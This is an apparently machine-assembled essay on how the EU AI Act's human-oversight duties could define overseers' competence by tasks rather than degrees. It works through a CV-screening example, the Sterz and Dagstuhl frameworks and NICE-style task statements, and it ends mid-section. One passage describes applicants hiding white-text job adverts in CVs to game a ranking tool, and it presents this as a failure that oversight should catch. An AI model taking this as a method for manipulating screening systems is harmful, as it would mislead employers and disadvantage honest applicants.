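# Specifying who oversees high-risk AI by tasks and competences rather than formal qualifications

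## What the law asks of the people who oversee high-risk AI

People assigned to oversee an AI system monitor it in use and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, requires this oversight for high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories subject to its strict requirements, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to competent people, but the Act does not specify what that competence consists of or how to demonstrate it. A rule-maker could define it by listing the tasks an overseer must perform and the abilities those tasks need, or by requiring a degree, licence or certificate. Both approaches assume that oversight will work if the rules describe the right person, which some researchers doubt.

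Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads several hundred CVs for each vacancy and ranks the applicants. A recruiter opens the top twenty CVs and invites six people to interview, and her job description says she oversees the tool. Her employer could judge whether she is fit to do so by her degree in human resources, her fifteen years of hiring, or her half-day course from the tool's supplier. It could also test whether she can pick out rankings it knows to be wrong, and she might fail that test despite her degree, experience and training.

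In draft guidelines of 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes that line and gives sifting CVs as an example of a high-risk purpose. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* applies the draft to a tool that ranks job applications and classes it as high-risk even when an HR manager signs off the final hire.

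Two organisations share responsibility for enabling her to oversee the system. The provider, here the software company, develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, here her employer, uses the system under its own authority. According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, providers are responsible for the basic implementation of oversight tools, and deployers must then assign the oversight to suitable people.

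### What the provider must make possible

The first paragraph of Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the recruiter's case, the provider might build in a prompt that appears when she rejects fifty applicants in a minute. It might also instruct her employer to have a colleague re-read a sample of the rejected CVs.

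Article 14(4) contains the nearest thing in the Act to a list of what overseers do. The provider must supply the system in such a way that it enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The recruiter's version of each is an illustration and does not come from the Act:

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies. She knows which kinds of post the tool suits, and she notices when it starts to place everyone with a career break near the bottom.
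- (b) Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. She knows that a ranking will colour her reading of a CV before she has opened it.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the interpretation tools available. She knows whether a score of 80 compares an applicant with the other applicants or predicts something about performance at work.
- (d) Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She invites the applicant in 140th place.
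- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. She suspends the ranking for a vacancy halfway through.

The tendency in point (b) is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, without enough checking. The Act's wording is a little narrower and covers only relying or over-relying on output. If the recruiter interviews an unsuitable applicant because the tool placed him third, she has relied on its output. If the tool should flag applicants who lack a required licence but fails to flag one, she may miss the problem because nothing on the screen prompted her to look. Employers need to worry about both errors. Point (b) requires only awareness of the bias, and whether awareness reduces it is an empirical question.

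The duty to meet the five points falls on the provider, and on a plain reading it concerns the system as delivered, though employers will be tempted to use the points as an outline for a job description. A software company could meet the duty with a clear dashboard and good instructions, even if the recruiter never opens them. Some points are also easier to check on a real person than others. An employer can find out from records whether the recruiter ever overrode a ranking, but has no comparable way to find out whether she "remained aware" of something.

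The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as a face with a reference database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on such an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector could check whether a deployer followed this procedure. But the paragraph is as general as the rest of the Act about who the two people should be, requiring them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those fields include many of the obvious uses of these systems.

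### What the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) sets out the employer's share of the duty in one sentence. The people whom a deployer chooses as overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not define any of these terms.

The Act does not define competence, the first of these requirements. Article 3 now contains seventy definitions, set out in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cover "training data" but not human oversight or the competence and training of people. The only explanation comes from a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides the reading of an EU law but is not binding on its own. Under Recital 91, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special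 responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, overseers should have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". "Adequate" is no more exact than "necessary", but the recital does establish that competence includes some knowledge of AI, so fifteen years of hiring experience would not be enough by itself.

Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, which suggests that the legislators did not take either as proof of the other. On this reading, a recruiter who taught herself to use the tool still needs training, and one who has taken the course may still lack competence. The article sets no hours, syllabus, examiner or expiry date for the training.

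Authority here means the recognised power to override an output or stop the system without first asking permission. It is the deployer's counterpart to points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). If the recruiter needs her manager's consent before she departs from the ranking, she lacks this authority, even though the software company has built a stop button. Her employer grants that authority, so a course or diploma would not give it to her.

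Article 26(2) also requires the employer to provide support. Article 14(5) and recital 91 don't mention support, and the text gives no examples of it. Sensible examples would be time to read CVs that the tool has ranked low and a contact at the provider who can explain an odd result. An employer that gives its recruiter four minutes per vacancy has arguably breached Article 26(2), however well qualified she is.

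Recital 91 partly explains the word "necessary", which occurs twice. It refers to what overseers need "to properly fulfil those tasks", which are carrying out the provider's instructions for use and the human oversight itself. The standard therefore depends on the work. This favours defining overseers by tasks, since an employer cannot judge what is necessary until somebody has written down what the overseer has to do. An employer may still ask for a degree, because Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The same paragraph leaves other obligations under EU or national law untouched, so if such a law reserves a job for licence holders, using an AI tool does not change that. Articles 14 and 26 do not themselves require any diploma, licence or certificate.

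### The literacy duty and the amendment of July 2026

Article 4 places a wider duty concerning AI literacy on providers and deployers of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, loosened this duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the new text specifies that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy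 in any individual.

Recital 8 of the amending regulation gives the reasons: stakeholders had reported that a stringent obligation did not suit all types of provider and deployer, and data indicated an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have removed the direct duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted in March 2026 on keeping it, reworded as a duty to "support". The final text follows the Parliament's version almost word for word.

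National guidance follows the new wording literally. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that companies can comply with Article 4 without guaranteed levels of literacy, standardised training, external certification or an AI officer. It still advises them to document what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results.

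This change should not lower the bar for the recruiter. The new sentence in Article 4 begins "This obligation" and so limits only the general literacy duty, and the regulation amends neither Article 14 nor Article 26. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) agrees that deployers of high-risk systems remain subject to the more specific competence and training requirements of Article 26(2). A small doubt remains because the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a drafting note from February, mentions a recital clarifying that providers and deployers of high-risk systems keep their obligations related to AI literacy, but the final recital 8 has no such statement. The conclusion therefore rests on the structure of the text. The wording would still count against an employer who argued that the new Article 4 had left Article 26(2) without effect.

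The amendment's more immediate effect is to delay the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and biometrics. For systems that are high-risk because the product-safety laws in Annex I cover them, as with medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. Until December 2027, then, the recruiter's employer owes her only the softened literacy duty under the Act.

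Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. A private employer that keeps an old tool for ranking job applicants could therefore stay outside Article 26(2) indefinitely if the tool's design doesn't change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

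Two further changes affect overseers. For products under Section A of Annex I, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 accordingly. Those articles include the provider's design duty in Article 14 but not the deployer's staffing duty in Article 26. Under the amended Act, the Commission is also to issue guidelines on Article 26, which may explain what "necessary competence" means.

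### Tasks, competences and qualifications

An oversight task has a defined trigger, a required action and an expected result. For example, whenever the tool places an applicant who meets every essential criterion in the bottom half, the recruiter might have to read the full CV, make her own decision and record her reason before the shortlist closes. None of the five points in Article 14(4) is a task in this sense. Point (d), for instance, concerns disregarding an output "in any particular situation" but does not specify which situations call for this. Article 26(5) comes closer because it includes both a trigger and an action. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system used according to its instructions may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. However, this duty rests on the company,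 and someone inside it must first notice the possible risk.

Competence is the proven ability to use knowledge and skills to perform a task to a stated standard. This follows the European Qualifications Framework, the EU's reference system for comparing national qualifications, whose definition covers the use of knowledge and skills in work or study. A formal qualification is a degree, licence or certificate by which a recognised body attests that a person has met set standards. This is also close to the Framework's definition. Both competence and qualifications involve proof, but they differ in what the person has proved, to whom and how recently. The recruiter's university examined her years ago on a broad subject, while her employer could test her this month on the tool she uses. The two can overlap, since the Framework compares qualifications by what their holders know and can do, and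 a certificate could in principle attest exactly the competence that an oversight task needs.

Proof of competence, whatever its form, can concern two different kinds of skill. Domain expertise is skill in the work the AI system does or assists, such as judging applicants, reading scans or deciding cases. Expertise in overseeing is skill in handling the system itself: knowing how it tends to fail, noticing when it is failing and acting on that. *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on courts under the AI Act, considers the possibility that courts will assign oversight of their decision-support systems to the judges who use them. Such a judge reviews each output and decides whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Her domain expertise is about as well attested as any profession's, but her legal training may not have taught her anything about how the software arrives at an output or in which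 kinds of case it goes wrong.

Article 14(4) requires both kinds of expertise. The recruiter needs to know what makes a good applicant to notice that the tool has ranked one too low. To notice that it has done this only to applicants with foreign degrees, and only since the last software update, she has to check its behaviour across many cases, which is closer to quality control than to recruitment. A data analyst might be good at finding such patterns but bad at judging applicants. Existing degrees and licences mostly certify domain expertise, because the professions are older than the AI systems. A rule that relies on them therefore needs a further argument that domain expertise also equips people to monitor how a system behaves.

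Before the Act took its final form, Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, described the Commission's proposal as the first general and sharply worded oversight requirement for AI in European law, and asked what people are to oversee, when and by whom. The same questions apply to the final text. The list in Article 14(4) partly answers what people are to oversee. On when, Article 14 refers to the period in which the system is in use but sets no interval for checks and no share of outputs that a person must review, so the recruiter could look at every ranking or one in a hundred. On by whom, the Act does not define the terms Article 26(2) uses to describe overseers, and it leaves employers free to organise the oversight.

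It is also possible that a better answer to "by whom" would not help much. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that empirical research suggests people do not reliably fulfil their oversight tasks, and that they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. A sharper definition of competence addresses the lack of competence but not harmful incentives, such as a recruiter's bonus that depends on how fast she fills vacancies.

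On the task-based view, rules should set out what an overseer must do, when and to what standard, and accept anyone who can prove they have the abilities the work needs. On the qualification-based view, rules should require a degree, licence or certificate, so that a recognised outside body vouches for the overseer, not just the employer. Sceptics hold that neither approach will make oversight work if people are poor at catching a machine's errors, or if their organisations don't give them the time, power or motive to act on the errors they catch.

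## The case for defining oversight by tasks and competences

Supporters of the task-based view can start from the Act's wording. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, reads the five points of Article 14(4) as a list of what overseers must be able to do. None of the five is about a person's education. The duty falls on the provider, but its work achieves little if the employer appoints someone who cannot interpret a score.

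Oversight work also differs from one system to the next. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) compare a factory robot that helps with assembly to an AI tool that recommends university applicants. The robot's overseer might need a stop button or manual controls and have milliseconds to use them. The admissions overseer may only need to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A single diploma would probably not prepare someone for both jobs.

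No established degree seems to cover oversight in general, though the evidence for this is indirect. Sterz and colleagues (2024) list educational programmes for overseers as work still to be done. Gaube, Langer and colleagues wrote in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific technical competences, such as understanding how models behave and fail. This part of the case would weaken if universities began to offer a recognised degree in oversight.

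Several people may share the oversight of one system. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for gradual changes in the tool's performance, known as drift. A rule that required every overseer to hold the same qualification, such as a radiology credential or a technical degree, would exclude either the safety officers or the radiologist.

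Finally, a title does not show that its holder can do the task. Sterz and colleagues consider someone competent at a task if they know what to do and are able to do it. The recruiter's degree is weak evidence that she can spot a bad ranking, because the tool that produces the rankings did not exist when she graduated.

The task-based view depends on Sterz and colleagues' account of what an overseer needs and on Gaube and colleagues' form for writing it down. Neither group set out to argue against degrees and licences.

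### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They identify four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably.

*Causal power* means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter has it if she can invite an applicant whom the tool ranked low. She has only what the researchers call a pseudo-option if the stop button does not work or if her colleagues routinely ignore her changes.

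An overseer has *epistemic access* when she knows enough about the situation in which she has to decide. She needs to know roughly what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow if she did. This may include social or cultural knowledge, without which she could misjudge some risks.

*Self-control* means that an overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through. An overseer who has hardly slept may lack it. A healthy, well-trained overseer may also lack it if her job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander, as could happen when watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

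*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overturns high rankings for people of colour. He has the power, knowledge and self-control to do the job, but he uses them to cause harm.

They define an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold. They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling someone effective means they are effective enough for the setting they work in.

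This argument is conceptual rather than experimental. Its definitions also rely on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". The researchers defend this vagueness as essential, since different settings call for different levels of knowledge and power. Someone still has to decide what these words mean for each system, and describing the overseer's tasks is one way to do so. For example, what counts as sufficient knowledge for the recruiter depends on what she has to notice and do.

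Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the four conditions because it overlaps with them. A competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use her causal power well. They doubt that an incompetent person could be effective. But competence is not enough, since a competent recruiter may lack permission to depart from the ranking, or may not care whether it is fair. A task-based rule therefore has to cover more than knowledge and skills.

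The researchers also name sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and match each with the conditions it affects. Training for the oversight role is the only factor they link to all four conditions. Domain expertise, which most professional degrees certify, counts towards epistemic access and sometimes causal power, but not towards self-control or fitting intentions. This favours the task-based view, but only mildly, because the researchers say some of these links still need considerable empirical study. Describing the overseer's abilities will not change the ten factors that concern the system's design or the workplace, such as time pressure and conflicts between roles.

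Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions with Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, using the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, as later corrected. They match the points on understanding the system and interpreting its output with epistemic access, and the points on overriding and stopping it with causal power and self-control. Their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the Act. They call Article 14(4) "a loose collection of items", since it includes both a concrete stop button and a vague duty to enable understanding. The article names automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. It covers the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. If a hiring tool has misread a CV, a recruiter could interpret the score correctly and still reject a good applicant. Supporters of the task-based view therefore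 cannot simply copy the article's five points into a job description.

### The Dagstuhl framework

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of discussions at a seminar on human oversight of AI, which Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hosted in the summer of 2025. Its twenty authors accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. One of them, Johann Laux, had earlier reported that people do not reliably fulfil their oversight tasks.

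Oversight can be defined as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

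The framework separates two layers. The task layer consists of the work that the AI system does or assists, the system itself, its users and the organisation around them. In the hospital example, this includes the search for bleeding, the scanning tool, the clinicians who read the flagged images and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has four similar parts: the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the people assigned to it and the organisation around them. The framework defines people by their roles, so one person can appear in both layers. A radiologist who uses the tool for a diagnosis works in the task layer, but she is also an overseer when she overrides a wrong output.

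Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three types of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. The recruiter does this when she rejects a ranking for one vacancy.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns over days or weeks, and can lead to a redesign or retraining of the system, or to changes in how people use it. An analyst does this when he finds that the tool has marked down foreign degrees since its last update.
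- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer does this when she uses complaints from applicants to demand a correction from the provider.

All three types of overseer follow the same loop. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. An intervention changes what happens in the task layer, so they go back to monitoring. In the hospital, a radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it and changes the report. Safety officers meanwhile review the pattern of false alarms, a committee may limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead may suspend it and report to the vendor. Overseers of one type can also alert those of another when they find a problem they cannot fix themselves.

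The paper then breaks monitoring and intervention into preconditions. To monitor well, overseers need to have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, permission and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. An employer can use these preconditions to work out why its oversight has failed. If the tool never displays the text it extracted from a CV, training won't help the recruiter notice that it missed half of an applicant's work history.

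For practical use, the authors turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight. Under oversight personnel it has four main entries:

- abilities or competencies, meaning the knowledge and skills the role needs
- authority, such as the power to halt the system
- responsibility, which covers duties, thresholds for decisions and procedures for passing a problem on
- intentions, meaning the goals and priorities that guide the person

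These entries match three of the four conditions in Sterz and colleagues quite closely. The fourth, self-control, has no entry of its own, although an employer could record workload and staffing under the organisation's constraints. The template also has no entry for how well a person must perform or how they can prove it, which is a larger gap for anyone using it to appoint overseers. It was designed to document oversight and expose flaws in the oversight design, not to appoint overseers.

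### What the template showed in hiring

Members of the group tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Their hiring case is a tool that scores recorded video interviews. It transcribes each applicant's answers and scores their fit from 0 to 100, using a module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower the score.

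Gaube and colleagues report that documenting the roles and decision thresholds for this case revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each of the two formally designated overseers might assume the other would deal with a problem and neither would. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions and better mechanisms for accountability. This is useful, but the evidence is modest, because they found the risk by filling in a form about an example, without watching overseers at work, and did not measure whether the form led anyone to catch more errors.

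The completed hiring form assigns oversight to three kinds of people. A hiring manager checks whether the tool is suitable for each applicant, a technician follows its performance across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems raise issues of fairness. The form gives each a competence and a duty but no authority entry. It lists stopping the tool among the interventions for the technician and the compliance officers, without specifying whether they need permission. The air traffic control form is clearer on this point, since it allows controllers and supervisors to override a recommendation immediately and disable a malfunctioning system. The hiring form also leaves decisions to intervene to each person's training, duties and discretion, and sets no numerical threshold at which the technician must act. The template's instructions allow users to leave out entries, so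 an employer could follow them and still produce an equally incomplete form.

Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also reduce unfairness in hiring. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable, her two duties conflict. Her employer could give the fairness work to someone else, but would then risk the diffusion of responsibility that the Dagstuhl group found. It can reduce both the conflict and the diffusion by splitting the work into tasks and giving each task a single named owner.

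### Tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity

The United States has a well-developed model for describing work by tasks and competences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE), which publishes a common vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out its current form. It describes the work in task statements and the people who do it, whom it calls learners, in knowledge and skill statements.

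NIST defines a task as an activity directed toward achieving organisational objectives, and a skill as the capacity to perform an observable action. Several related task statements can make up a work role. According to the *NICE Framework Skill Search* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, a task may need several skills, and a skill may serve several tasks. NIST's *NICE Framework Core Components* adds the competency area, a cluster of related knowledge and skill statements that correlates with a person's capability to perform tasks in a domain.

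NIST's *TKS Authoring Guide* sets strict drafting rules. A task statement begins with the activity and contains one task. A knowledge statement begins with "Knowledge of" and names one concept, and a skill statement begins with "Skill in", followed by a verb for one observable action. NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Task Statement Updates* keeps knowledge and skills out of task statements to separate the description of the work from that of the worker.

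Earlier versions of the NICE framework also had ability statements. Petersen and colleagues merged these into skill statements, which focus on what the learner does, and NIST (2022) describes how the programme used its authoring guide to rework the old ability statements. The AI Act would benefit from a similar revision. Article 14(4)(b) refers to awareness, which an employer cannot check. A drafter following the NICE rules could replace this with "Knowledge of automation bias" and "Skill in judging a CV before seeing its rank", the second of which an employer can watch an overseer demonstrate.

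The approach is not tied to cybersecurity, and NIST has published a playbook that any organisation can use to build similar frameworks. The NICE statements describe the work and what the person must know and be able to do, but an oversight role also needs a trigger for each task, a standard of performance, the authority to act and a form of proof.

### Writing a role step by step

The drafter starts from the risks, because the purpose of oversight is to reduce them. For recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed source. It describes a toolkit of questions for companies that build hiring systems, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The paper divides a typical system into five stages. The system extracts information from the CVs and the job description, converts the text into numbers that a computer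 can compare, scores each applicant, and produces a shortlist, and HR staff then make the final decision. Errors can occur at every stage, and to answer one of the toolkit's questions, the provider matches each risk it has identified with an oversight measure. A drafter who works through these stages soon comes to errors in reading the CV, which Article 14(4) does not mention because they are errors in the system's input.

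Suppose the risk is that the tool ranks suitable applicants too low. The next step is to derive a task from that risk. In the earlier example, the recruiter reads the full CV of any fully qualified applicant in the bottom half, but the trigger for this task is flawed. She opens only the top twenty CVs, so she won't know such an applicant exists unless the tool flags him, and the tool may have ranked him low because it misread his qualifications. In the terms of the Dagstuhl framework, she lacks the necessary information.

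A better trigger would not depend on the tool's own judgement. Before each shortlist closes, the software could mix twenty CVs drawn at random from the bottom half with the top twenty, and hide the ranks until the recruiter has judged all forty against the essential criteria. This applies an idea that Sterz and colleagues discuss, that people may judge an AI output better after making up their own minds.

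If 300 people apply and the tool has wrongly placed three suitable applicants in the bottom 150, a random sample of twenty from that group will include at least one of them about 35% of the time. If the same fault recurs over ten vacancies, the samples will include at least one case about 99% of the time, and four cases on average. Checking samples is therefore a good way to discover a recurring fault, but it gives little protection to any one applicant. Discovering the fault also depends on somebody looking at the results from all ten vacancies together, which is a separate task for a systemic overseer.

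Once the task is clear, the drafter lists the knowledge and skills it requires. The recruiter must know the essential criteria for the post and be able to apply them consistently to a CV without seeing its rank. She doesn't need to know how the software converts text into numbers. An analyst who looks for patterns across vacancies must understand the tool's logs and be able to tell a real change from chance variation. Listing skills for each task helps keep out impressive-sounding requirements that the work doesn't need.

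The drafter then sets a performance standard, which an assessor must be able to measure. For CV screening, the standard could be "finds at least nine of ten suitable applicants whom the assessor has placed among the low-ranked CVs" rather than "reviews CVs carefully", which is too vague to measure. These planted cases are seeded errors, known wrong outputs that an assessor mixes with real ones. The required level of performance depends on the harm a miss would cause and on what a person can realistically achieve.

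Next, the drafter checks that the owner has the authority to take every action in the task without asking a manager. This step also shows how much time the task takes. At three minutes each, the extra twenty CVs take an hour per vacancy, and if the employer doesn't allow that hour, nobody will do the task.

Last, the drafter decides what proof to accept. This could be a practical test, a record of past performance, or a certificate showing that the person has the specific skill at the required standard.

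### A worked example for CV screening

The table applies the method to the recruiter's employer. Several of the risks come from questions in the toolkit by Punzi and colleagues. The tasks, standards and numbers are examples, and an employer would have to set its own.

| Risk | Owner and task | Knowledge and skill | Standard | Authority | Proof accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a CV and loses part of the applicant's work history | **Recruiter.** When an extracted profile has a blank field or a gap in dates, compare it with the original CV and correct it before the ranking runs | Knowledge of the CV layouts that the tool reads badly; skill in comparing a profile with its source | Corrects 19 of 20 planted errors | Edit the profile and rerun the ranking | Timed exercise on profiles with known errors |
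| The tool ranks suitable applicants too low | **Recruiter.** Before each shortlist closes, judge the top 20 CVs and 20 random ones from the bottom half with ranks hidden, and add any suitable applicant | Knowledge of the essential criteria; skill in applying them without seeing the rank | Finds 9 of 10 suitable applicants planted among the low-ranked CVs | Add an applicant to the shortlist without permission | Work sample with seeded errors |
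| The tool disadvantages a group, such as people with foreign degrees or career breaks | **Data analyst.** Each month, and after each software update, compare shortlisting rates and the recruiter's corrections across groups, and investigate any gap above the set limit | Knowledge of fairness measures and their limits; skill in telling a real change from chance variation | Detects a planted shift of the agreed size, with no more than one false alarm in ten test files | Suspend the tool for all vacancies | Exercise on logs with planted shifts; a statistics degree counts for the knowledge but not the skill |
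| Managers use the tool for posts it does not suit, such as executive posts when the provider built it for engineers | **Compliance officer.** Before the tool handles a new type of post, compare the post with the provider's stated purpose and refuse any use outside it | Knowledge of the provider's instructions; skill in classifying posts against them | Classifies 10 of 10 sample posts correctly | Block the tool for a type of post | Written exercise on sample posts |
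| A fault has affected shortlists that recruiters have already used | **Compliance officer.** When anyone suspends the tool, list the affected vacancies, arrange a manual review and make any report the law requires | Knowledge of reporting duties; skill in tracing decisions through the logs | Produces a complete list within one working day | Reopen a shortlist; contact the provider and the authority | Practice drill |
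| Something goes wrong that nobody has foreseen | **Recruiter.** When an applicant's rank does not fit the CV and she cannot explain why, hold the shortlist and send the case to the analyst the same day | Knowledge of the tool's normal behaviour; skill in describing a mismatch so that someone else can check it | Reports 8 of 10 planted mismatches of a kind absent from her training | Hold any shortlist | Work sample with unfamiliar errors |

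Three people share the six tasks, and each task has one owner. The recruiter keeps the tasks that require judgement about applicants. The analyst checks for unfairness between groups, so the recruiter does not have to choose between that aim and filling the post quickly. If the recruiter forwards a strange case and nothing happens, the table shows who should have investigated it.

No single degree covers all the tasks in the table. A qualification in human resources is relevant to the recruiter's first two tasks but has little to do with the analyst's. In a small firm, the recruiter might take on all six tasks if she passed all six tests, although she would then have the conflict of roles that Sterz and colleagues describe.

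### Do task lists become box-ticking?

Critics can object that task lists get too long. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues has 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. It covers the provider's duties under eight parts of the Act, not just oversight, but a company could easily treat it as a form to complete. Long lists are common in cybersecurity too. An unofficial compilation, *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category*, lists between 74 and 205 task, knowledge and skill statements for each of seven work roles. A manager would probably not test anyone on all 205 statements.

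The wording of an item matters more than the length of the list. Punzi and colleagues want their questions to prompt reflection, and they ask for evidence to support the answers. But one question asks whether overseers have received documentation or training on how the system works, and a company could answer yes after only emailing them an attachment. A manager can't tick off the recruiter's second task in the table so easily, because the recruiter passes only if she finds the applicants. Task statements invite box-ticking when they describe an activity without a result, or when nobody checks the result.

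Starting from the risks also keeps the list of tasks short, because the drafter can remove any task that doesn't reduce a risk. Gaube and colleagues tell users of their template to treat its bullet points as examples and drop those that don't apply. Licence requirements also allow box-ticking, since an employer can meet them without learning anything about how the licence holder handles the tool.

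These replies only partly answer the objection. People adapt to whatever an employer measures, and a recruiter who works out what planted CVs look like could pass the test without getting better at her job. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that if overseers have to file a report each time they override an output, they may not override it when they lack a good explanation. A drafter can lessen this problem by requiring the same short note whether the recruiter follows the ranking or departs from it. But the employer will have to keep paying for someone to change the test cases and watch for empty notes.

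### Can a list cover failures that nobody foresaw?

The other serious objection is that the list can cover only the failures its drafter foresaw. Suppose applicants move up the ranking by pasting the job advertisement into their CVs in white text, which the software reads but people cannot see. If the drafter had never heard of this trick, no task on the list would cover it.

An overseer working from a list can still catch such a failure if the triggers describe effects instead of causes. "Check for hidden text" covers one trick, but "Report any rank that does not fit the CV" also covers many others, because the recruiter will open a highly ranked CV and find little in it to justify the rank. The last row of the table works this way, as does the analyst's monthly comparison, which can reveal a change between groups before anyone knows why it happened. The analyst can then find the cause,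 and the drafter can add a specific task to the list. In the Dagstuhl framework, real-time overseers normally pass information to systemic overseers in this way.

The reply does not cover failures that leave no visible mismatch in a single case and fall outside the groups that the analyst compares. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI models or agents interact, and that these systems may need restrictions built in before anyone uses them. Assigning more tasks to human overseers would not make real-time oversight of such systems feasible.

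An open-ended task also requires more skill than the others. A short course can teach the recruiter which CV layouts the tool handles badly. But to recognise that a rank is odd for a reason nobody has described to her, she needs a well-developed sense of what a good application for that post looks like. Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that a policy fixes in advance from those that overseers work out on the spot, and give professional expertise as an example of what guides the second kind. Drafters can name that expertise in a skill statement and test samples of it, but people usually acquire it through years of education and practice. A test with ten unfamiliar errors also covers only a small part of what might go wrong.

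## The case for requiring formal qualifications

People who want the law to require formal qualifications can hope that a broad education, such as the roughly three years of an engineering degree or the longer training for a medical licence, prepares overseers for failures nobody has listed. They can also argue that an authority can check a qualification before anyone is harmed, and that the employer no longer decides whether its own overseer is competent. On their view, a licence also gives the overseer some support when she disagrees with management, and courts can apply the rule without expert help.

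### Checking overseers before harm occurs

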